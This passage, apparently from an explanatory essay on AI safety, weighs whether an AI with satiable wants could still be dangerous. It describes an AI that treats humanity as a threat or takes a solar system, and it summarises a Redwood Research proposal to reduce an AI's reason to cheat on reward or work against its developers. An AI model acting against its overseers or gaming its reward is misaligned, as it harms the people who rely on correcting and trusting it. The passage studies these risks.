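They also argue that an AI with a working limit on what it wants could still be dangerous. It might be satisfied with a single solar system, which could be ours. It might want little and still see people as a threat because they could build a rival. On this view, danger depends more on power and indifference than on whether the agent ever has enough, so reliable satiation would remove only some of the risk.

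For less powerful systems, a limit could be more useful. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* proposes that developers give an AI some of the harmless things it turns out to want, as long as they haven't caught it behaving dangerously. For example, they could give a high reward score to an AI that wants one, which would leave it with less reason to cheat or work against them. The post acknowledges that this might make the AI try less hard or leave more ambitious goals as its main motivation, and that the method would no longer be enough once AI systems became vastly more powerful than humanity.
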